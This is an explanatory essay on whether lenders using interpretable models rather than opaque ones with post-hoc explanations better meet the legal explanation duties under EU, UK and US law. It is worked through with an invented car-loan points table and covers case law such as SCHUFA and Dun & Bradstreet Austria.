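# Models built to be interpretable as a basis for legal and regulatory explanation

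## What an interpretable model is and who asks for explanations

An interpretable model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose own structure lets a person see how each input leads to the output. Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use models to help decide who gets credit, insurance, jobs or benefits, and they may have to explain those decisions to the people affected, to supervisors and to courts. They can build a model that people can read, or use one that nobody can follow and produce explanations afterwards with a separate method. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much legal difference this choice makes.

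Suppose a lender refuses an applicant a car loan because its model scored them below the cut-off. The applicant asks why. Some months later, a bank supervisor reviewing the lender's models asks the same question, as does the judge hearing the applicant's lawsuit.

The applicant needs a reason they can act on or dispute. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that a list of mathematical weights does not give a consumer such a reason. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that a contestable explanation would need clear reasoning from statements that could turn out false, and some way of changing the decision if they do. Unlike "insufficient score", "two late payments in the past year" meets that standard, because the applicant can dispute it with bank statements. In India, for example, the Reserve Bank's Fair Practices Code already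 requires a lender to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The supervisor cares less about one car loan than about whether the model is sound. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They used a list of ten kinds of information an explanation might include, such as the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data, the system's accuracy and the names of the people accountable for it. The supervisors wanted all ten for every use of AI under discussion. Staff at one of the two banks that discussed consumer credit thought supervisors needed neither the reasons for particular outcomes nor the accuracy figures. The study covered only 21 people, and the bankers may have known the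 rules less well. Still, the bankers tended to think only of the model, while the supervisors considered everything around it, including who is accountable for the quality of the data.

To decide whether the refusal was lawful, the judge needs the facts of the case, the rules that apply to them and an argument connecting the two. Górski compares the lender to a court that hears an expert witness. The court may follow the expert, but it cannot give the expert's opinion as its only reason.

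### A points table and a thousand trees

Suppose the lender uses the following table (the figures are invented) and approves anyone who reaches 50 points.

| Input | Best band | Middle band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | none: 30 | one: 15 | two or more: 0 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | under 30%: 25 | 30–50%: 12 | over 50%: 0 |
| Time with current bank | over five years: 20 | two to five years: 10 | under two years: 0 |

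The applicant has one late payment, spends 55% of income on debt repayments and has been with the same bank for four years. The score is 15 + 0 + 10 = 25 points, which means a refusal. Anyone can redo the sum and see that the applicant lost the most points on debt, and that bringing repayments under 30% of income would raise the score to exactly 50.

*The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) calls a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each input contributes to the prediction. The points table easily meets this definition. It is a simple additive model, which scores each input separately and sums the scores. Real credit scoring has long used similar models. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and Lipton notes that the company gave interpretability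 as a reason.

An ensemble of a thousand decision trees could replace the table. Each tree is a branching series of yes/no tests ("Is debt above 40% of income?") that ends in a number, and the ensemble adds up these numbers. If each tree is eight tests deep, one applicant's score depends on eight thousand tests. Hundreds of them may involve debt, each after a different series of earlier answers, so high debt does not lower the score by a fixed number of points.

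The lender could disclose every tree in the ensemble, but the model would still be what Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call inscrutable: its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they "defy practical inspection". They trace inscrutability to a model's mathematical properties. A model is easier to follow when it has few inputs and each input's effect is steady, runs in one direction and makes no sudden jumps. The points table does jump at the edge of each band, but it has only three inputs and each one's effect runs in one direction. The ensemble can lack all four of these properties.

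A model can also be opaque because its owner hides it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and proprietary functions as black boxes. If an outside vendor kept the points table confidential, even that simple model would be opaque to the applicant. Disclosure would solve that problem, but the thousand trees would still be too complicated to understand.

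### Explaining afterwards, and faithfulness

A lender with the thousand trees still has to give the applicant an explanation. It can use a post-hoc method, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, to explain the model's output afterwards. Babic and Cohen describe this arrangement with three functions. The first, *g*, is the true relation between people's circumstances and whether they repay. The opaque model, *f*, is an estimate of *g*. The lender then fits a simple model, *h*, to imitate *f*, and takes the reasons from *h*, which did not make the decision.

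That describes LIME well and some other methods less well. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the applicant's data for the answer to change. It can come from querying *f* itself, and it can then be exactly true but still leave out most of how *f* reached its result.

Such an account is faithful if it describes what the model really did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the account is to people. Suppose the trees marked the applicant down for a recent change of job combined with a short time with the bank. In the lender's data, people who have just changed jobs also tend to carry more debt, so *h* can reproduce most refusals from debt alone, and the letter to the applicant names debt. This reason is plausible but unfaithful, so the applicant could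 pay off the debt, apply again and still be refused. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case, using the example of a judge reading a prediction of reoffending.

Rudin thinks the defect is inherent, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, and the lender would then not need the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust it. That conclusion is too quick, because the lender can check whether *h* and *f* give the same answer for any one applicant. But the check can't establish that they gave it for the same reason. Rudin's argument is harder to answer on this point, because a model that imitates another almost perfectly may use completely different inputs.

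Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an approximation loses information, but they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Nobody has settled how to measure faithfulness. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

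Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without checking it. Researchers had applied it to attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight different words of a text, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights gave faithful explanations. A points table needs little checking because the model computes the score by adding up the points. But explaining the score may not explain the decision. At the Dutch banks that Kuiper and colleagues studied, most refusals of consumer loans were based on national lending standards, which set simple limits on how much a person may borrow, regardless of what the AI system indicated, so even an accurate explanation of the model would have given the wrong reason for those refusals.

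### Explanation and justification

The judge's question differs in kind from the applicant's. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a distinction between an explanation, which shows how the system arrived at a prediction, and a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. In law, a justification must also show that the decision was permissible. For the car loan, the explanation is that 15 + 0 + 10 falls short of 50. A justification would be that borrowers who spend over half their income on debt have defaulted far more often on this lender's past loans, that the law allows lenders to consider this, and that the figures for this applicant were right.

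Writers disagree about how explanation and justification are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Malgieri, treats explanation as part of justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. Under that definition, a lender could justify a refusal with excellent grounds that played no part in it. Babic and Cohen object to this in post-hoc explanations, which they call "insincere-by-design". They cite a rule of US administrative law that allows a court to uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The rule binds public bodies and not private lenders, but where a similar rule applies, a justification depends on a faithful explanation of how the decision was made.

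An explanation can also be faithful without justifying the rule it describes. Suppose the points table deducted ten points for applying after midnight. Everyone could read the rule, and the lender's data might support it, but nobody could say why it held or whether the hour was a proxy for something a lender may not consider. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive. They regard explanation as necessary but not sufficient for the law's purpose, which is to make it possible to evaluate the basis of a decision. They would look for the rest of what is needed in records of how the developers built the model and which alternatives they rejected.

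Górski goes further and calls purely technical explanations in consumer lending a "regulatory fiction". The evidence supports a narrower claim, because it comes largely from studies in which lawyers and other prospective users struggled with the output of post-hoc tools, such as text with some words highlighted. It applies less to a points table, although Górski adds that even interpretable models usually take some skill to read.

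### A matter of degree

Babic and Cohen doubt that anyone can say exactly how simple a model must be to count as interpretable. They place models on a spectrum from a tree of two or three "if-then" statements to a neural network with millions of parameters. Even to understand a logistic regression, a reader has to be comfortable with odds and logarithms.

A decision tree with twelve levels can have 4,096 end points. Lipton distinguishes being able to work through a whole model in one's head from being able to make sense of each of its parts, and this tree allows only the second. He also separates the size of a tree from the length of one path through it. The applicant's path is twelve yes/no answers, which fit in a letter, but a supervisor who wants to know whether the tree treats similar people alike has to compare thousands of paths. For the supervisor, such a tree is readable only in principle,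 and Lipton suggests it may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Long lists of rules also become hard to read, however simple each rule is, as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Researchers who want trees to stay readable therefore limit their depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does.

The inputs have to be readable too. If the points table listed "customer segment 14" instead of "late payments", the arithmetic would be just as clear, but the applicant would learn nothing. Lipton excludes models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs for this reason. He adds that a weight can mislead even when its label is plain. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas thought unreadable inputs were largely not a problem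 in credit, because experts usually craft the inputs by hand, such as length of employment. By 2021, one of the Dutch banks was feeding a stream of customers' transactions into its credit model.

It is awkward for a regulator to rely on an intuitive sense of which models are interpretable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, object that nobody can audit such a standard, and they propose a test. An assessor splits the model into parts, states what each part does, gives evidence that the statement is true, and then does the same for how the parts combine. The model is inherently explainable if such statements can cover all of it. A large regression might fail this test while a sparse neural network, one with few connections, passes. The test covers only how the model works, and Merry and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass it and still be wrong about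 the world. They also define an explanation relative to an audience and a purpose, so explaining a model to the supervisor does not necessarily explain it to the applicant.

### The claim to be tested

Much current advice leans toward the view that a firm is in a better legal position with a model built to be interpretable than with an opaque model explained afterwards. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, advises developers to prefer inherently interpretable models whenever performance allows. The view combines three questions that can have different answers.

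Legal duties typically concern an explanation's content and require a reasonable level of clarity, according to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026). Such duties don't specify a type of model, so they could favour interpretable models only indirectly, through how much an explanation must contain and how accurate it must be.

Rudin says that interpretable models yield better reasons because they supply their own explanations, and denies that accuracy usually suffers. Babic and Cohen also prefer interpretable models but expect a real loss of accuracy in some cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists regulators, auditors and affected people as audiences for interpretable models, with the proviso that a firm must test the accuracy claim rather than assume it.

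When someone challenges a refusal, a lender that can show exactly how it reached the decision starts from a stronger position than one relying on an approximation, but it also shows the other side exactly what to attack. Rudin favours interpretable models partly because people can more easily detect and debate bias in them, which also helps a claimant's lawyer in court.

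## What European and UK law requires a firm to explain

The car-loan applicant can demand an explanation under several European laws, each of which requires something different from the lender. Which laws apply depends on whether the decision was fully automated, whether the loan is consumer credit, and whether the scoring system is high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The lender has to check all three every time, because one refusal can trigger more than one duty.

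| Law | Trigger | Who owes the explanation | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller: whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the consequences for the person | May 2018 |
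| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer: whoever uses the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 or later in effect |
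| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The controller | Information about the decision | February 2026 |

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) think the rules on credit checks probably provide that authorisation. Even then, the applicant must be able to put their side, contest the outcome and have a person step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic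 involved".

Many lenders have an employee sign off on the model's proposal. That alone doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. Lawyers have long accepted that the employee needs the training and the authority to depart from the proposal. But according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, a common view was that Article 22 no longer applied once a person could review each case, even if that person tended to trust the machine too much.

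The law was also unclear when one company produced a score and another used it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to meet their payment obligations. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender usually can't explain a score it has bought and the agency wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made.

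Whether an agency owes anyone an explanation depends on what the lender does with the score, so the agency can't tell from its model alone. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the agency has taken a decision under Article 22. If a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, the agency probably hasn't. An agency therefore needs to know how lenders use its scores, and it would be sensible to require them by contract to disclose this.

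These rules may change. According to *AI Act*, an overview from the law firm DAC Beachcroft (Kowalski, 2026), the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a separate bill, which the European Parliament was still considering in August 2026.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

*SCHUFA* settled who has to explain a score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her not creditworthy by automated means.

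CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not allow her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

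CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company still had to disclose to her. The expert listed the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check because the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in 2022.

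On 27 February 2025, the court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. It said that a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively use the right to comment on it or contest it. The controller must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to that person's data, in a form that is concise, intelligible and easy to access.

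A firm does not meet this standard by handing over its algorithm. The court ruled out both "a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It cited earlier guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities advise controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and do not necessarily expect the full algorithm. The court also held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a controller of the duty to explain them. The customer must at least be able to understand which of their data the controller used in the decision and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

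The formula and intervals on the expert's list might therefore not give a customer an explanation, and a customer could have one without them. The court suggested that the company could instead give CK a simpler explanation by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the car loan, the lender might say, "If your debt repayments had been under 30% of your income instead of 55%, we would have approved the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can also give for an opaque model. The court did not make this a general rule. It said that the Vienna court "could" find such an explanation sufficient for profiling like this, and left the assessment to that court.

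The court was stricter about the mismatch between the two results. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one CK had seen, she could demand the profile itself under the ordinary right of access to personal data. The company would also have to explain the difference, including how it had reached the unfavourable result, since even a clear explanation of another calculation would not be enough.

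Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state can't fix in advance the result of weighing the interests involved. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see.

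A firm must therefore give the customer a short account in plain words. If it invokes secrecy, it also needs a complete record of how it calculated the score, which an official can compare with what the customer received. The scores of other customers, which the expert had wanted to show CK, would go to the same official if the company argued that they were protected.

### Consumer credit since November 2026

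Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the applicant for the car loan no longer has to show that a machine decided alone. The article also covers lenders whose loan officers make real decisions with the help of a score. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also state their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing, even if the applicant does not ask.

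A directive binds member states, which then write it into national law. Applicants will normally rely on that national law, and its wording can differ between countries. The directive does not cover mortgages, so someone refused a home loan still depends on the GDPR or, in time, the AI Act.

The directive also limits what information the lender may consider. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use information from social networks or sensitive categories of data, such as health data. An explanation that truthfully names the inputs will show whether the lender kept to these limits. If "customer segment 14" included social media activity, for example, a clear explanation would reveal that the lender had broken the law.

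### Article 86 of the AI Act

Outside consumer credit, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions can still fail to cover people. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a model, and a recruiter then reads every file and chooses whom to interview. If the recruiter weighs each case properly, the decision isn't solely automated. But the employer may still have made it on the basis of the model's output, which is enough for Article 86 of the AI Act.

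*Article 86* of the EU AI Act (English text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It covers the systems listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for recruitment, public benefits, credit scoring (except for detecting fraud), and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

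The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the AI Act, refer to decisions that rest "predominantly" on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the SCHUFA judgment had already removed much of the need for a separate right by widening Article 22 of the GDPR while the Act was still under negotiation. They argue that Article 86 must still reach somewhat further, since lawmakers must have meant it to add something. In their reading, it applies to any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the outcome.

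According to Kowalski's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. The provider can assess for itself that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that such an exemption also removes the right to an explanation under Article 86. But they don't think an employer can avoid that right by saying it used a high-risk system only for something minor, because employers could then avoid it whenever they wanted.

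Article 86 will add little in consumer credit. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the directive together provide most of that right.

### Whether the Omnibus delays Article 86

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The deadline will therefore not move automatically if the standards are late.

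Article 86 formally already applies, because it is not among the postponed provisions. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The exceptions include Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It requires a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. One can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and doesn't need Article 6 to identify a credit-scoring system. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is harder to answer. If a high-risk system came into use before the date on which Chapter III applies, "this Regulation" applies to its operators, including deployers, only if they significantly change its design after that date. Every credit-scoring system in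 use in December 2026 came into use before December 2027, so the lenders using them would not owe an explanation under Article 86.

This is an inference from the wording, and a court could reject it. Neither the new timetable nor its recitals mention Article 86, and Chapter III now has several starting dates, so "the date" in the transitional rule is less clear than it looks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the exemption as one from the postponed high-risk requirements, and on that reading one could argue that it does not cover Article 86. But the text refers to the whole Regulation, so the case for delay is stronger.

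Deployers will have to tell people that they used a high-risk system, and Wendehorst and Dorffner note that many people will learn of the system only through that notice. But the duty to give notice is in a postponed section, so a job applicant in late 2026 may have a legal right without any reason to suspect that it exists.

The exemption for older systems continues after 2027, so a lender can keep an unchanged scoring system without taking on the new duties. If the system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing a model made of a thousand decision trees with a points table would almost certainly count as a significant change or a new system. The exemption therefore gives a lender with an opaque model a reason to keep it, even though the law also requires clear explanations.

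Even once Article 86 takes effect, enforcement may be weak. The Act sets maximum fines for a list of breaches that doesn't include Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that member states must still provide effective penalties. The Omnibus supports this reading by requiring national penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. A consumer who wants damages must prove that the firm failed to explain, that the failure deprived them of a chance to challenge the decision, and that the challenge would have succeeded. Consumer conciliation would be cheaper, but in Austria it generally requires a contract, which a rejected loan applicant doesn't have.

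### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under the EU version, a firm may make a significant decision by machine alone only if one of three exceptions applies. A UK firm may generally do so if it provides safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

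A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, a firm must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. This raises a question similar to the one in SCHUFA, because an employee who merely passes on a score has little meaningful involvement. If a decision is solely automated, the firm must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The new articles don't specify how detailed the information must be. Article 15 of the UK GDPR still gives people the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take the 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet into account when they interpret that phrase, but it does not bind them.

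Guidance from the UK regulator comes closer than any of the legislation to advising firms on which model to choose. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, tells firms to match a model's interpretability to its use and its impact on the people affected. A firm that chooses an opaque model should first consider the risks and then make sure that its explanation tools describe the model's behaviour reliably and accurately. The guidance was never a statutory code, and the regulator put it under review after the 2025 Act. A lender does not break the law by disregarding the guidance, but it may find its choice of model harder to defend.

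### Whether any of these laws requires an interpretable model

None of these laws requires a firm to use an interpretable model. They describe the explanation an applicant must receive, using terms such as "meaningful", "clear" and "comprehensible", and leave the choice of model to the firm. But the Court of Justice of the European Union doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, so the firm bears the risk of choosing a model it can't explain. A lender may use a thousand decision trees, but it breaks the law if it can't explain what they did. The AI Act's separate duties on technical documentation and on instructions for deployers serve supervisors and the firms that use a system.

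An interpretable model makes the duty easier to meet chiefly because the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A lender using the points table applied 15 + 0 + 10 and can state that in its letter. If a lender using the trees takes its reasons from a simpler imitation of them, its letter may be clear and concise but describe a principle that the lender did not apply. The court did not say how close an approximation has to be, so a lender that relies on one can't be sure it has met the duty.

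The court's suggestion about varying the data gives the points table a smaller advantage. The lender can show with either kind of model that lower debt would have changed the answer. With the points table, the lender can also list every route to approval in a few minutes. The applicant could bring repayments under 30% of income, or have no late payments and either repayments of 30–50% of income or more than five years at the same bank. With a thousand trees, a search will find some of the routes, but showing that it has found them all takes much more work.

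Yet the Austrian case suggests that a readable model does not by itself protect a firm. The expert asked for a value for each factor and for the intervals within which different data receive the same value, which sounds very much like a points table. If so, the company could have explained its model on one page, and it lost in the Austrian courts because it kept the table secret and gave the customer information that did not match the result.

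Parts of these duties also have nothing to do with the model's structure. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, but a table of points cannot show whether a loan officer was free to overrule the system, or whether national lending standards determined the refusal, as they often did at the Dutch banks. The lender needs records of who or what made the decision, no matter how many inputs the model has.

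A readable model is also easier to copy. The invented table has nine values, and a competitor could rebuild it from enough letters explaining how different answers would have changed the score. The lender can ask an authority or a court to limit what applicants see, but it must first give that body the table and then persuade it that the values should be kept from applicants.

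## What United States law requires a firm to explain

In the United States, a lender that refuses the car loan must tell the applicant why, even if no computer was involved. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires an adverse action notice with the specific main reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* applies the rules to every method of evaluating credit, whether a loan officer uses judgement or a model produces a score. American lenders therefore don't need to determine when a decision counts as fully automated, a question that arises under European law.

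Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes two aims for requiring lenders to explain adverse credit decisions. The first is to discourage discrimination, which is less likely "if creditors know they must explain their decisions". The second is to show applicants where their credit standing falls short.

### Who receives a notice

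The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of having all the information it normally considers. It can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that they have a right to them. The rules also cover businesses that apply for credit, although the deadlines are less strict for some of them.

Adverse action includes more than refusals. A lender takes adverse action if it closes an account because of a past late payment, or if it won't offer the interest rate an applicant asked for and the applicant rejects its counteroffer. Closing an account that is currently in default doesn't count. An informal inquiry can also trigger the duty to explain. If a lender's website invites people to check whether they qualify, and the lender evaluates someone's details and turns them down, it has treated the inquiry as an application.

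When a car dealer sends one application to several lenders, a single notice can cover all the refusals, but it must show which lender gave which reasons.

### What the reasons must contain

A lender can't satisfy Regulation B by telling an applicant that they scored 25 points and needed 50. That may accurately explain the refusal, but it isn't specific enough. Under the rule, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, citing internal standards or the failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

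The reasons must also be the principal ones. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers notices, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may not omit a principal reason or name a factor that its scoring system didn't score, and the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

This in effect requires the explanation to be faithful to the model, though the law does not use that word. A letter would breach the requirement if it cited debt when the thousand-tree model had lowered the applicant's score because of a recent job change.

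United States law requires much less detail than European law, however. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". For the car loan, it could write "debt repayments as a share of income" without mentioning the applicant's 55% or the 30% that would have brought approval. A European lender might have to give those figures.

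The lender also does not have to justify the factor. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that the lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. If the points table deducted points for applying after midnight, and this was a main reason for a refusal, the lender would have to write "time of application". The applicant would then know which factor to dispute, but the lender would not have to explain why it counted.

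### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary describes two ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The choice can change the answer. The averages below are invented, but the applicant's points come from the car-loan example.

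| Input | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Debt repayments | 0 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| Time with current bank | 10 | 13 | 3 | 11 | 1 |

The applicant did worst on late payments when compared with people who barely passed, but worst on debt, by a wide margin, when compared with everyone. The lender may use either ranking. The choice hardly matters with only three inputs, because a sensible letter would name both late payments and debt. But if a model has thirty inputs and the letter lists four, the choice of average may determine which reasons the applicant sees. Even a model that anyone can read is therefore not enough to determine the "principal" reasons.

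Another method is to compare the applicant with a perfect score. Measured this way, the applicant lost 25 points on debt, 15 on late payments and 10 on time with the bank. The commentary doesn't list this method, and a firm may use an unlisted method only if its results are "substantially similar" to those of a listed one. Here the reasons fall in the same order as in the comparison with all applicants. But if hardly any applicants had been with their bank for more than five years, the firm would attribute nearly every refusal partly to a short banking relationship, and applicants would learn little about why others succeeded.

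Both named methods require a separate score for the applicant on each factor. Points tables and other additive models provide these scores. The thousand-tree model doesn't, because the effect of debt depends on the applicant's other answers. A lender using it has to construct the scores with feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to the output, and then argue that the results are similar enough to the comparison the named methods require, which it can't make directly. The commentary doesn't forbid this or explain how to do it. An additive model's advantage under US law is clearest here, because its owner can follow the named methods exactly.

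### Refusals that the model did not cause

If a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons for a refusal must come from whichever part the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan because of their employment record, the letter must give the officer's reasons, even if the model also scored employment. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses after a review, the lender must draw reasons from both the model and the review. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons in total is still unhelpful.

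Some lenders automatically refuse credit in certain cases, such as after a bankruptcy, and must then disclose the specific factor that led to the refusal. National lending limits like those the Dutch banks apply would seem to fall under the same rule.

The lender therefore has to record which stage produced the refusal, and it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason unless it lacked the data to decide.

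### Key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing a loan to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The lender may have to list five if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit report was a key factor.

These factors explain the score but may not explain the refusal. Suppose high card balances had lowered the applicant's credit score, but the lender refused the loan because debt repayments took up 55% of income. The lender's letter must list the card balances under the FCRA and the debt repayments under ECOA. According to the CFPB, a lender can't meet the ECOA duty by listing the key factors behind the score or by disclosing that it used a credit report.

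A lender that relies heavily on a bought score must still explain why it refused an applicant. Neither the score nor the factors supplied with it are enough, so the lender depends on its supplier for more detail. In Europe, under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency that produced the score may have to give the explanation itself.

### Complexity as an excuse

Regulation B dates from a time when most scoring systems resembled the points table. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

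In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB addressed the sample notices attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons that a lender can tick. It said that a lender satisfies the duty through "proper use" of these forms, but that ticking the nearest box isn't proper use when the real reason is missing from the list. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, ticking "insufficient projected income" probably wouldn't satisfy the duty.

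The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It was also cutting back enforcement, and thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was generally non-binding. The bureau said that much of its earlier guidance went beyond the statutes, but its example concerned bank fees for account information, and it didn't argue that either circular had misread the law on notices. It said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

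The duty remained in force because the circulars hadn't created it. Neither the statute nor the regulation contains an exception for a lender that says its model is too complex to explain.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it means for the lender |
|---|---|---|
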